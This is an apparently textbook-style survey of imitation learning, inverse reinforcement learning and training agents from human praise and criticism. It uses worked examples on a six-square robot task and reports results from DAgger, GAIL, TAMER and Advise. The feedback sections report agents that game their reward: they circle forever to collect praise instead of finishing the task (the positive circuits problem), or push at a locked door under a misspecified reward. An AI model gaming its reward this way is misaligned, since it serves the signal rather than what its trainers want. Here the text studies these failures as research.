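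The amount of human help varied between tasks. For assembling boxes, each round used 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections, and throughput first fell, then doubled after the second round. Training combined both kinds of attempt, so the contribution of the corrections cannot be isolated from this result. Two other tests used no corrections. In one, two rounds of 300 attempts raised throughput by 50 per cent for folding T-shirts and shorts. In the other, after two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot folded a shirt with its collar facing up 97 per cent of the time. People still had to judge the attempts and reset the scene.

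Amin and colleagues call a takeover "a disruptive event" and note that even expert operators can't guarantee consistent corrections or improve subtle qualities such as speed. They use corrections to fix large mistakes and to get the robot past difficulties it would not overcome by exploring on its own. In their view, corrections alone do not provide the optimal supervision that the theory behind DAgger assumes.

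### Repeated rounds of correction

Corrections alone can still greatly improve a robot's policy if people keep correcting the latest version. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight tasks, including preparing breakfast bowls and packing books. They ran four rounds of HG-DAgger with 25 episodes each and retrained the policy after every round. Average success rose from 25.6 to 93.9 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent when they added 100 ordinary demonstrations instead. In two simulated tasks, four rounds beat a single batch of 100 correction episodes by 3.6 and 10 percentage points, because later corrections could address the improved policy's mistakes.

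The time people spent in control per episode fell by 72 per cent between the first and fourth rounds. The final policies succeeded without supervision at least 90 per cent of the time on every task, so the decline was not just due to supervisors becoming more tolerant. The figure excludes the time people spent watching. On the four household tasks, an episode took about 83 seconds on average, so 100 episodes required more than two hours of supervision per task, plus time for resets.

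Training on everything the robot did, including the stretches when nobody intervened, worked almost as well as HG-DAgger on one simulated task (88 against 90 per cent) but far worse on the other, which involved picking strawberries (11 against 93 per cent). People may leave an action uncorrected even when it is too poor for the robot to learn from.

### New labels for old attempts

Discarding the robot's own actions still leaves recordings of many useful situations. *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026) keeps those situations and replaces the actions. Each later version of the policy predicts an action for each old situation, and if the predictions agree closely enough, the latest one becomes the new label. Since several versions can share the same mistake, the method treats any action within a margin of the label as acceptable. The margin equals the distance between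 the new action and the old one.

Removing either precaution lowered the success rate in a simulated assembly task. The rate fell from 98.9 to 9.5 per cent when the program skipped the agreement check, and to 36.3 per cent when it made the policy match the new labels almost exactly.

Relabelling raised a real robot's success at picking two tomatoes and putting them in a bowl from 40 to 80 per cent, over 20 trials per method, without any additional human data. Part of the gain came from keeping short fragments of human correction that the original method discarded. This change alone raised success to 60 per cent. The human data was 12,000 demonstration samples and 5,700 correction samples. At ten steps a second, that is roughly 20 minutes of demonstrations and under ten minutes of corrections, not counting the time spent watching the robot.

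## Inferring the reward behind a demonstration

EIL and RLIF use the moments when a person takes over to infer what that person wants. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) similarly infers a reward from complete demonstrations, and a program can then train a policy to earn that reward.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies. Suppose someone leaves a box on the six-square floor that blocks the way up from the starting square. A policy cloned from the demonstration keeps driving into the box, but a planner that knows the rewards takes the detour to the left, which still earns 6.

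Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards are consistent with an expert's policy. Suppose the reward R(s) depends only on the state. Every action in a state then earns the same immediate reward, so the expert's action can only be optimal if it leads to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to:

Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, π_E(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every state s and action a

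Here V is the value of each state under the expert's policy. Because V is a linear function of R, a linear program can search the rewards that satisfy these inequalities. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, so Ng and Russell prefer the reward under which the expert's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards. Two of their three algorithms need the expert's whole policy, and the third works from recorded runs.

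### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set a more modest goal, which is to do as well as the expert without necessarily finding the expert's reward. Their method needs a model or simulator of the environment, some demonstrations, and a list of features f(s) that might matter to the expert, such as which lane a car is in. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(s) = w · f(s), with unknown weights w. A policy's expected return is then

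J(π) = w · F(π), where F(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ)]

F(π) is the policy's feature counts, the discounted total of each feature over a run. Two policies with the same counts earn the same return whatever the weights are. If their counts are a distance ε apart, their returns differ by at most ε for any w of length 1 or less. The algorithm brings the counts together in four steps:

1. Start with any policy and measure its feature counts.
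2. Find the w, of length at most 1, for which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is ε or less.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for w, measure its counts and go back to step 2.

The result is a list of policies. A designer can pick a good one, or the program can choose one at random at the start of each run, using probabilities that bring its average counts close to the expert's.

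On the six squares, let the features count arrivals at the dock, falls into the stairwell and other moves. The expert's counts are (1, 0, 1), and the half-trained robot's are (0.75, 0.25, 1.25). The weights that best separate them are proportional to (+1, −1, −1). The best policy for these weights goes up and then right, as the expert does, so the algorithm stops after one round.

It has matched the expert, but its weights are very different from the true +9, −10 and −1. Once the box is in the way, the detour earns 1 − 3 = −2 under the learned weights and the stairwell earns −1, so a robot that replans with them drives into the stairwell. The guarantee covers performance in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, and Abbeel and Ng point out that their algorithm need not recover the true reward.

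They tested it on a simulated motorway, where one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. A designer picked one policy for each style from 30 rounds of training. The "nice" driver never hit another car, and the learned policy almost never did. The "nasty" driver tried to hit as many cars as possible and was in collision 11.7 per cent of the time, compared with 13.3 per cent for the learned policy. A third driver stayed in the middle lane, ignored the traffic and was in collision 6 per cent of the time. The algorithm gave collisions a weight close to zero for this driver, which fits someone who did not care about them either way, although the theory does not guarantee that the weights will be this sensible.

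### Giving every route a probability

Feature matching does not determine a unique policy, because many mixtures of policies can have the same counts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the most random distribution over runs that still matches the demonstrations. If f(ζ) is the total of each feature over a run ζ, this distribution is

P(ζ | w) = exp(w · f(ζ))/Z(w)

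where Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f(ζ)) over all possible runs. Runs with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a run about 2.7 times as likely. This is the form for environments without chance events. With chance events, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on the expert's behaviour.

The inputs are much the same as before. Training chooses w to maximise the average log-likelihood of the m demonstrations, and produces both reward weights and a policy that chooses actions at random in the right proportions:

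L(w) = (1/m) Σᵢ log P(ζᵢ | w)

∇L(w) = f̄ − Σₛ D_w(s) f(s)

In the gradient, f̄ is the average feature total in the demonstrations and D_w(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under the model. If a feature's average total is higher in the demonstrations than under the model, the update increases that feature's weight.

Suppose a person controlling the robot goes straight to the dock in eight runs out of ten, takes the detour once and falls into the stairwell once. Their average counts are (0.9, 0.1, 1.1). For simplicity, this example includes only these three routes. With all weights at zero, the routes are equally likely, so the model's expected counts are (0.67, 0.33, 1.33) and the gradient is (+0.23, −0.23, −0.23). The expected counts match the person's when the weight on ordinary moves is −1.04 and the dock's weight is 3.12 higher than the stairwell's. The routes then have probabilities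 of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, as in the data.

Real tasks have too many routes to list, so the program makes a backward pass from the end of the task, adding up exp(reward) over all the ways to continue from each state. Those sums give the action probabilities, which a forward pass uses to calculate expected visits. The program has to repeat both passes whenever the weights change.

Ziebart and colleagues used the method to model how taxi drivers choose routes around Pittsburgh. They collected GPS data from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their road network had over 300,000 segments, which they described by 22 features such as road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. They trained on 20 per cent of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

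| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips with at least 90% of the distance matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Separate choice at each junction | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The model of separate choices can give equally good routes different probabilities. If three routes are equally good but two of them share their first turning, the model splits the probability equally at each junction, so those two get 25 per cent each and the third gets 50. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. Its predictions are better by a statistically significant but small margin, and assuming that drivers take the fastest route already predicts most of the distance they drive.

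### Training against a classifier

Both methods rely on features that a designer has chosen. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, remove this requirement, and skip the step of finding a finished reward function. They start from a policy's occupancy measure, the discounted number of times it visits each state and takes each action there:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

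Only one policy can produce a given occupancy measure. Ho and Ermon prove that running maximum-entropy IRL and then training a policy on the resulting reward is equivalent to bringing the policy's occupancy measure close to the expert's. IRL's penalty on complicated rewards determines how to measure closeness. With no penalty, the two occupancy measures match exactly.

An exact match would be a bad aim in practice, since a few demonstrations leave out most of the states that the expert would eventually visit. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) therefore uses a neural network, the discriminator D, to generalise from them. D receives a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the learner. The full objective is

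min_π max_D E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_{π_E}[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

where H(π) measures the randomness of the policy and λ is the weight on it. The inputs are demonstrations and an environment to practise in. In each round, the learner collects runs, the discriminator trains to tell them from the expert's, and the policy takes a small reinforcement-learning step with −log D as its reward.

With unlimited data, the best D is the learner's share of all visits to a state-action pair. In 100 runs each, the half-trained robot goes up from the starting square 50 times and the expert 100 times, so D is 50/150, or one third, and the reward for going up is 1.10. The expert never goes left from there, so D for going left is 1 and the reward is zero. The reward changes as the robot improves. Once its behaviour matches the expert's, D is one half wherever they go and the reward for every step is 0.69.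 The reward then contains no information about the task, so GAIL's useful output is the policy. Getting a reward that could be reused after the box appeared would require another method.

Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning and two feature-matching methods on nine simulated control tasks, using trained networks as experts and demonstrations of about 50 steps each. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. On Humanoid, a simulated human figure that learns to walk, GAIL matched the expert with every dataset size, while cloning never exceeded 60 per cent. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the feature-matching methods did worse than random actions. Cloning did better than GAIL on Reacher, in which a simple arm reaches for a target.

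### Why matching visits helps, and what it costs

Behavioural cloning evaluates the learner's actions only in states the expert visited. Matching occupancy measures also penalises the learner for reaching states the expert would not have visited. For example, the car that only repeats its previous action stays in one place for the whole run, which a discriminator would soon detect.

The effect on the bound is simple to work out. Let d_E and d_π be the shares of time steps that the expert and the learner spend on each state-action pair, and let Δ = ½ Σ|d_E − d_π| be the mismatch between them. If each of the T steps earns between 0 and 1,

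J(π_E) − J(π) = T Σ (d_E − d_π) R ≤ TΔ

In a 100-step task, a mismatch of 1 per cent lowers total reward by at most one unit. The cloned policy that lost 37 units in a task of this length had a mismatch of 37 per cent, the share of time it was off the expert's path. IRL trains the policy to reduce this mismatch, though any that remains can still lower the reward.

A learner that has drifted from the expert's states has to find out which actions lead back to them. DAgger can query the expert, but GAIL has to find these actions by trial and error. In Ho and Ermon's experiments, GAIL needed about as much interaction with the environment to imitate each expert as it had taken to train that expert from the true reward. They suggest starting from a policy trained by behavioral cloning to reduce the interaction needed.

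Older IRL algorithms also have to solve a complete planning problem each time they adjust the reward. *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) identifies having to both fit a reward and solve the resulting task as the main drawback of IRL. GAIL takes one policy step per round instead of solving the task completely.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

IRL cannot identify a unique reward, even with unlimited demonstrations and a perfect expert, as a two-state example shows. A robot is either in a corridor or in a charging room, and in each place it can stay or go through the door. Staying in the charging room earns a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the optimal policy is to enter the room and stay.

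If the reward is a constant, such as zero everywhere, every policy earns the same return, so the expert's policy is among the optimal ones. Adding a constant to a more informative reward does not change the optimal policy either. Nor does adding

γφ(s′) − φ(s)

where φ assigns any number to each state, s is the current state and s′ is the next. Researchers call this potential shaping. The table gives each action's reward, followed in brackets by its optimal Q-value. In the last row, φ is 10 for the corridor and 0 for the room.

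| Reward function | Corridor: stay | Corridor: go through | Room: stay | Room: go through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 (8.1) | 0 (9) | 1 (10) | 0 (8.1) |
| True reward + 5 | 5 (58.1) | 5 (59) | 6 (60) | 5 (58.1) |
| True reward + γφ(s′) − φ(s) | −1 (−1.9) | −10 (−1) | 1 (10) | 9 (8.1) |

In every row, the best action is to go through the door from the corridor and to stay in the room. The last row hardly looks like a reward for charging, since it pays 9 for leaving the room and charges 10 for entering. But what the robot earns by leaving, it loses again when it returns. Over a whole run the added terms are

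[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

and everything cancels except −φ(s₀), which no later action can change. A constant is a special case of the same formula: φ = −50 in both states adds 5 to every reward.

The cancellation may not hold in tasks that can end early. For example, adding 2 to every reward on the six squares changes the reward for an ordinary move from −1 to 1, so the robot does best by driving back and forth forever.

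Rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment can lead to different behaviour in another. Suppose the program has stored the last row as a list of rewards for actions, and someone locks the door while the robot is in the room. Trying to go through now leaves the robot where it is, but the list still gives a reward of 9 for trying. Pushing at the door forever is worth 90 and charging is worth 10, so the robot pushes at the door until its battery is flat. If the program had stored the reward as a function of the next state too, the added terms would have cancelled here as well.

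### Evidence that narrows the choice

A demonstration behind the locked door would have exposed the mistake, because the expert goes on charging. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show how much such evidence can achieve. They assume an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, and whose action probabilities the learner knows exactly. Every reward that fits one environment then has the form

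R(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

with a free choice of v(s) for each state. This is potential shaping again, with φ = −v. If the expert has the same reward in a sufficiently different environment, or plans with a different discount factor, the learner gets a second set of equations. In the charging example, two discount factors give four equations in four unknowns, and solving them determines the reward up to an added constant. The taxi drivers supplied evidence of this sort without any special effort, because each trip had its own destination and Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the drivers' preferences stayed the same.

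An assumption about the expert's errors can also help. A perfect expert reveals which action is best but not by how much. A common alternative is the Boltzmann-rational expert, who chooses each action with a probability that depends on its value:

P(a | s) = exp(αQ*(s, a))/Σ_a′ exp(αQ*(s, a′))

Q* is the action value under optimal behaviour, and α sets how reliably the expert picks the better action. With α = 1 and the true reward, the expert leaves the corridor 71 per cent of the time. If every reward were twice as large, the figure would be 86 per cent. A learner that knows α can therefore infer the scale of the reward from how often the expert makes mistakes. It still cannot tell whether the reward includes potential shaping, because shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount.

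Some methods keep track of uncertainty about the reward instead of settling on one. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli) estimates the whole set of rewards that fit the data. Bayesian IRL assigns each reward a probability, which lets a robot act cautiously where plausible rewards differ. The usual Bayesian algorithm proposes a reward, solves the planning problem to get its Q-values, and checks them against the demonstrations. It may repeat this thousands of times. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) proposes Q-values first and calculates the reward from them, which takes little more than a subtraction. In the charging example, the reward for leaving the room is 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0. The paper's method, ValueWalk, ran faster than its predecessor on small problems and imitated experts better than the previous best Bayesian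 algorithm on continuous ones.

### When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

All these methods need an assumption about how people turn what they want into actions. The operator in the six-square example fell into the stairwell as often as they took the detour, so maximum-entropy IRL assigned the two routes equal reward. If the box then blocked the direct route, the learned reward would give the robot no reason to prefer the detour to the stairwell. That would be right if the operator did not mind which route the robot took, but badly wrong if they had misjudged where the stairs began. More data would not correct the error if the operator kept making the same mistake.

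*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how closely an assumed model must match the demonstrator's real behaviour for the inferred reward to be accurate. It covers optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy experts, and considers both wrong parameter values and the wrong kind of model. It concludes that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

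The charging example shows how this can happen with the discount factor. Suppose the expert's γ is 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.95 and infers the true reward plus 0.95φ(s′) − φ(s), with φ = 100 for the corridor and 0 for the room. This reward explains the demonstrations perfectly when γ = 0.95, but when γ = 0.9 the added terms no longer cancel and leave a bonus of 5 each time the robot ends a step in the corridor. Charging earns only 1, so the best policy is to leave the room and stay in the corridor.

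This example is a worst case, and a preference for small rewards would have ruled out its reward, which contains entries of 95 and −100. But it shows that a wrong model can fit the demonstrations as well as the right one, so a good fit does not guarantee that the model is right.

### Can a program learn how people plan?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate a demonstrator's reward from their way of planning, which is a problem for the obvious remedy of inferring both. They define a planner p as any function that maps a reward R to a policy. Observing a person reveals at most their policy, π = p(R), and for any reward there is a planner that would produce that same policy.

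Someone who always steers the robot to the dock may be a good planner who wants it to charge. They may also be a perverse planner who wants it in the stairwell but always does the opposite of what would help. Or they may want nothing and steer that way regardless. All three explanations predict the same actions. Unlike the ambiguity from potential shaping, this one can remain no matter how many environments we observe the person in, because the perverse planner would choose the same actions as the good one in all of them.

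The usual response in machine learning is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Adding two minus signs turns a good planner and its reward into a perverse planner and the opposite reward, so the two explanations are almost equally simple. Another very short explanation needs only the person's policy. Its reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

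These results assume a programming language that can express such operations briefly, as ordinary languages can. The further claim that the true explanation is more complicated than the trivial ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that a full account of human planning would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price of wine less. Even without this conjecture, the minus-sign argument shows that simplicity alone cannot distinguish a person's goals from their opposite.

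People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, the paper's term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. If someone sets a 6 a.m. alarm every evening and switches it off every morning without getting up, most observers conclude that they want to get up but struggle to, not that they enjoy setting alarms. An IRL program could reach the same conclusion if its designers built in a suitable assumption.

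Evans and colleagues did so for particular biases, including short-sighted planning and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Their program infers a person's bias and preferences together. Others train a network to represent the planner, starting from a Boltzmann-rational planner and letting the network adapt to systematic mistakes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, treats both approaches as ways to reduce errors in the model and examines how much error must be removed before the inferred reward can be trusted.

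Researchers can also measure how people plan on tasks where the reward is known, then use the result to interpret behaviour on tasks where it is unknown. This works only if people plan in much the same way on both kinds of task and the researchers are right about the reward on the first kind. For example, if they pay participants for points in a game but some would rather finish early, the program will record that preference as a failure to plan.

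## Training an agent with positive and negative feedback

A person who praises or criticises an agent evaluates its behaviour directly, so the agent doesn't have to infer what the person wants from how they act. But the feedback still has to be interpreted. A learning algorithm can treat praise as a reward to maximise over time, or as evidence that the agent's last action was correct. The same feedback can lead to very different behaviour depending on which interpretation the algorithm uses.

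### Praise as a reward to collect

Early systems used a person's feedback in place of a reward function. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) traces this approach to a 2001 paper by Isbell and colleagues on Cobot, a program that took part in LambdaMOO, a text-based online social community. Users rewarded or punished Cobot's actions, and Cobot used a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to increase the reward it received.

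From 2006, Thomaz and Breazeal published experiments on how untrained people use such a signal to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The robot's reward was the sum of the person's feedback and a reward from the task. People also used the feedback to guide what the robot did next, and they praised more than they criticised, possibly to encourage it. In one experiment, 16 of 18 people gave more positive than negative feedback during the first quarter of training, when the robot usually performed worst. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports the same bias in 45 of 46 people from two other experiments. Eight of them were training Tetris programs that could not clear ten lines a game.

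Frequent praise can teach an agent never to finish its task. Suppose the person supervising the six-square robot gives +1 whenever it moves towards the dock and nothing when it moves away. The robot goes up from the starting square and earns +1. It can then go right into the dock for another +1, which ends the run, or go back down for nothing and up again for +1. If it keeps going up and down, the decision to turn back is worth

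γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²)

| Discount factor γ | Enter the dock | Turn back and circle forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.37 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 4.74 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 49.7 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Circling earns the robot more reward than docking once the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.62. With γ = 0.99, the person would have to make the final praise worth about 50 times as much as ordinary praise to get the robot into the dock, and with γ = 1 no amount would be enough. The person could instead scold each step back as strongly as they praise each step forward, but people seldom criticise that much.

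Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, named this the positive circuits problem. They also noticed that earlier researchers had usually chosen low discount factors without explaining why. Researchers rarely set γ below 0.9 for programmed rewards, but Cobot used 0.7 and the kitchen robot 0.75.

### TAMER

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) sets the discount factor γ to zero. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) argue that a person who praises a move has already considered where it leads, so the agent doesn't need to add up later rewards. It only needs to predict how the person would respond to each action, which is an ordinary regression problem.

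Let h be the person's feedback and f(s, a) a list of features describing a state and an action. A simple version of TAMER predicts the feedback as a weighted sum, Ĥ(s, a) = w · f(s, a). After each piece of feedback it corrects the weights in proportion to its error:

w ← w + α(h − w · f(s, a)) f(s, a)

where α sets the size of the correction. The agent then takes the action with the highest Ĥ.

Suppose each state-action pair on the six squares has its own weight, all the weights start at zero, and α is 0.5. The robot goes left from the starting square and the person gives −1, so the prediction for left falls to −0.5. On its next run, the robot tries another action because the predictions for the others are still zero. If it goes up and gets +1, the prediction for up rises to 0.5, and it goes up from then on. In the top middle square, the prediction for entering the dock soon becomes positive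 while the prediction for turning back stays at zero, so the robot enters the dock and finishes.

Criticism makes the agent explore without random moves. Knox and Stone found this sufficient for many tasks, though it can fail if the trainer doesn't know about a good action. When the trainer gives no feedback, TAMER doesn't change its weights, because the trainer may be distracted or have left satisfied with the agent's behavior.

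People also need time to react. In Mountain Car, a simulated car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one, and it chooses an action about every 150 milliseconds. By the time someone presses a key, the car has taken several more actions. TAMER assumes that the feedback concerns one moment between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, with every delay in that range equally likely. Each action's credit, c, is the probability that it was under way at that moment. If the person presses the key just as an action ends, the credits are:

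| When the action took place | Credit |
|---|---|
| 0–150 ms before the key press | 0 |
| 150–300 ms | 0.25 |
| 300–450 ms | 0.375 |
| 450–600 ms | 0.375 |

The program adds up the features of these actions, weighted by credit, and uses the total in place of f(s, a) in the update.

Such spreading was unnecessary in Tetris because the program placed less than one piece a second. Nine people each trained a Tetris program after two practice runs. The table compares their results with published results for other methods.

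| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Lines per game at its best | Games needed to reach its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

TAMER learned far faster than the other methods but then stopped improving, and some of the others eventually performed thousands of times better. Most trainers stopped training by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the program's play further.

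In Mountain Car, 19 people trained agents for 20 episodes at a time. On average, their agents earned more total reward over those episodes than two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, that Knox and Stone had tuned carefully for the task. However, agents with the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the better version of Sarsa(λ). The four people without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

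### What a short-sighted agent cannot learn

With γ = 0, the person has to do all the planning. The agent learns which moves the person approves of but not what those moves are for. If a box later blocks the way up from the six-square robot's starting square, TAMER cannot work out that the detour still leads to the dock, so the person has to rate the detour as well.

Knox and Stone (2014) tested how far ahead an agent could usefully look. Like TAMER, their program VI-TAMER learns to predict human feedback. It then treats the predictions as rewards and keeps recalculating the best long-run plan. People recruited online used it to train a simulated robot on a 30-square grid, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Each person's robot used one of five discount factors between 0 and 1.

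Success fell as the discount factor γ rose. One person whose robot had a γ of 0.9 complained that the reward key did little and only the punishment key worked. Of the 42 reward models that people created, 35 contained at least one loop with positive total reward. Even among people who mostly criticised, half created such a loop.

Knox and Stone also reused the feedback of the 19 Mountain Car trainers, changing only the discount factor. With γ = 1, all 19 resulting agents performed as badly as possible, although they collected more predicted praise per episode than agents with γ = 0. Knox and Stone inspected five of them, and each was driving in circles. The trainers had taught short-sighted agents and might have responded differently to far-sighted ones, but the grid experiment does not have this weakness.

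Much of the problem went away when the program, instead of ending the run at the goal, moved the robot back to the start and let it keep earning rewards. On the six squares, a robot that keeps reaching the dock then earns +1 on every move, while one that circles earns +1 on every other move. With γ = 0.99, entering the dock is worth 100 and circling is still worth 49.7.

On the 30-square grid, this change made performance about equally good for all discount factors below 1. Knox and Stone then took the robots that had learned the task and blocked their usual route two squares before the goal. Nine of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 with γ = 0.9 and none with a lower γ. Some of the far-sighted robots had apparently learned where the goal was as well as how to get there.

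This approach is hard to extend to larger tasks. VI-TAMER updated its plan for every square 40 times per move, which is only feasible when there are few states. With a planner that concentrated on nearby squares, the robot took an average of 272 moves to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for VI-TAMER. Knox and Stone suspect that positive feedback causes this delay too, because the robot prefers to stay on squares where it has received praise rather than try unvisited ones, which still have a value of zero.

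In another experiment they added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. When reaching either the pit or the goal ended the run, the weaker planner did better than VI-TAMER, perhaps because it was worse at finding the loops that accumulated positive reward. They recommend short-sighted learning for current applications and continuing tasks for research on agents that plan ahead.

### Adding a task reward

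When a task already has a reward function, an agent can learn from both the reward and human feedback. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes their strengths as complementary. In chess, for example, the reward defines winning but may arrive only at the end of the game, while a person can comment on every move but makes mistakes.

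They tested eight ways to use a finished feedback model, Ĥ, in a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Four worked, and *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Knox and Stone, 2011) compared them on a second task. In the list below, R is the task reward, Q is the agent's estimate of an action's value, and β sets the influence of the feedback.

- **Reward shaping** adds βĤ(s, a) to R.
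- **Q augmentation** adds βĤ(s, a) to Q, both when the agent chooses an action and when it updates its estimates.
- **Action biasing** adds βĤ(s, a) to Q only when the agent chooses an action.
- **Control sharing** takes the action with the highest Ĥ with probability β, and otherwise lets the agent choose for itself.

In all of these except Q augmentation, β shrinks over time, so that the task reward eventually takes over.

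Action biasing and control sharing did best, beating both the feedback model alone and reinforcement learning alone in total reward and final performance on Mountain Car and Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart). Reward shaping made no significant difference on Cart Pole, even at its best setting.

The pattern makes sense because action biasing and control sharing change which actions the agent takes but leave its value estimates to the task reward. If the person praises a bad action, the agent tries it and learns its value from the task reward. Under reward shaping, the mistaken praise becomes part of the value estimate. The tests used feedback models from only two people on Mountain Car and one researcher on Cart Pole, so they compare the techniques but do not show how well each suits different trainers.

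### Feedback as evidence about the right action

Advise, an algorithm that Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced in *Policy Shaping* in 2013, does not treat feedback as an amount of anything. Each "right" or "wrong" is a noisy report on whether the action was the best one available. Let C be the probability that a label is correct, and let Δ be the number of "right" labels for an action in a given state minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action was as likely as not to be optimal before any feedback, the probability that it is optimal becomes

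P = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, one "right" gives 80 per cent, two give 94 and three give 98. If exactly one action in each state is optimal, the labels for the other actions count as well:

π_F(a) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ for all other actions)

Suppose that on the robot's starting square, up has two "right" labels, left has one "wrong" label and the stairwell has none. Advise assigns probabilities of 93 per cent to up, 1 per cent to left and 6 per cent to the stairwell. It then multiplies these by the probabilities the robot has learned from the task reward, and rescales the products to add up to 1. If the robot had learned probabilities of 20 per cent for up and 40 per cent for each of the other two actions, the combined probability for up would be 86 per cent.

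Under this rule, the robot gains nothing by circling, because repeatedly being told "right" for going up from a square makes it more confident in that action there without making the square a better place to return to.

A NeurIPS reviewer objected in published comments that counting labels still turns them into values. Arithmetically it does, since Δ is a score for each action. But Advise never adds these scores up over future steps, and adding them up is what causes the cycles.

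The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a person who misunderstands a situation will give the same wrong label every time. With C = 0.8, ten such labels produce odds of about a million to one in favour of the wrong action.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher on small versions of two video games, Pac-Man and Frogger. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise beat reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing in both games. When only 55 per cent of labels were correct, Advise performed about as well as an agent learning without a teacher, while the other three methods did worse than that agent in Pac-Man. When the teacher labelled half the actions and 80 per cent of the labels were correct, action biasing did better than Advise in Pac-Man but worse in Frogger.

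These tests favored Advise, because it was given the true value of C while the other methods kept settings chosen for perfect feedback. Underestimating C made Advise ignore useful labels. Overestimating it helped in these tests, but in general it can lead to a poor policy, especially if feedback is rare. Reward shaping also ran into the positive circuits problem when labels were rare or unreliable, and Pac-Man moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost approached.

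### What silence means

TAMER and Advise learn nothing from steps without feedback. But some trainers praise good moves and ignore bad ones, while others speak up only when something goes wrong. Loftin and colleagues designed SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) to take account of this. It describes a trainer by three numbers: μ⁺, the probability of silence after an action the trainer thinks is right; μ⁻, the probability of silence after one they think is wrong; and ε, the probability that they misjudge the action. The chances of silence are then

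P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

Suppose a trainer criticises 90 per cent of apparent mistakes, praises only 10 per cent of apparent successes, and misjudges one action in ten. This trainer stays silent after 82 per cent of right actions and 18 per cent of wrong ones, so silence counts as mild praise. With a trainer who has the opposite habits, the percentages swap and silence counts as criticism. If the trainer responds to apparent successes and apparent mistakes at the same rate (μ⁺ = μ⁻), silence gives no information about whether the action was right.

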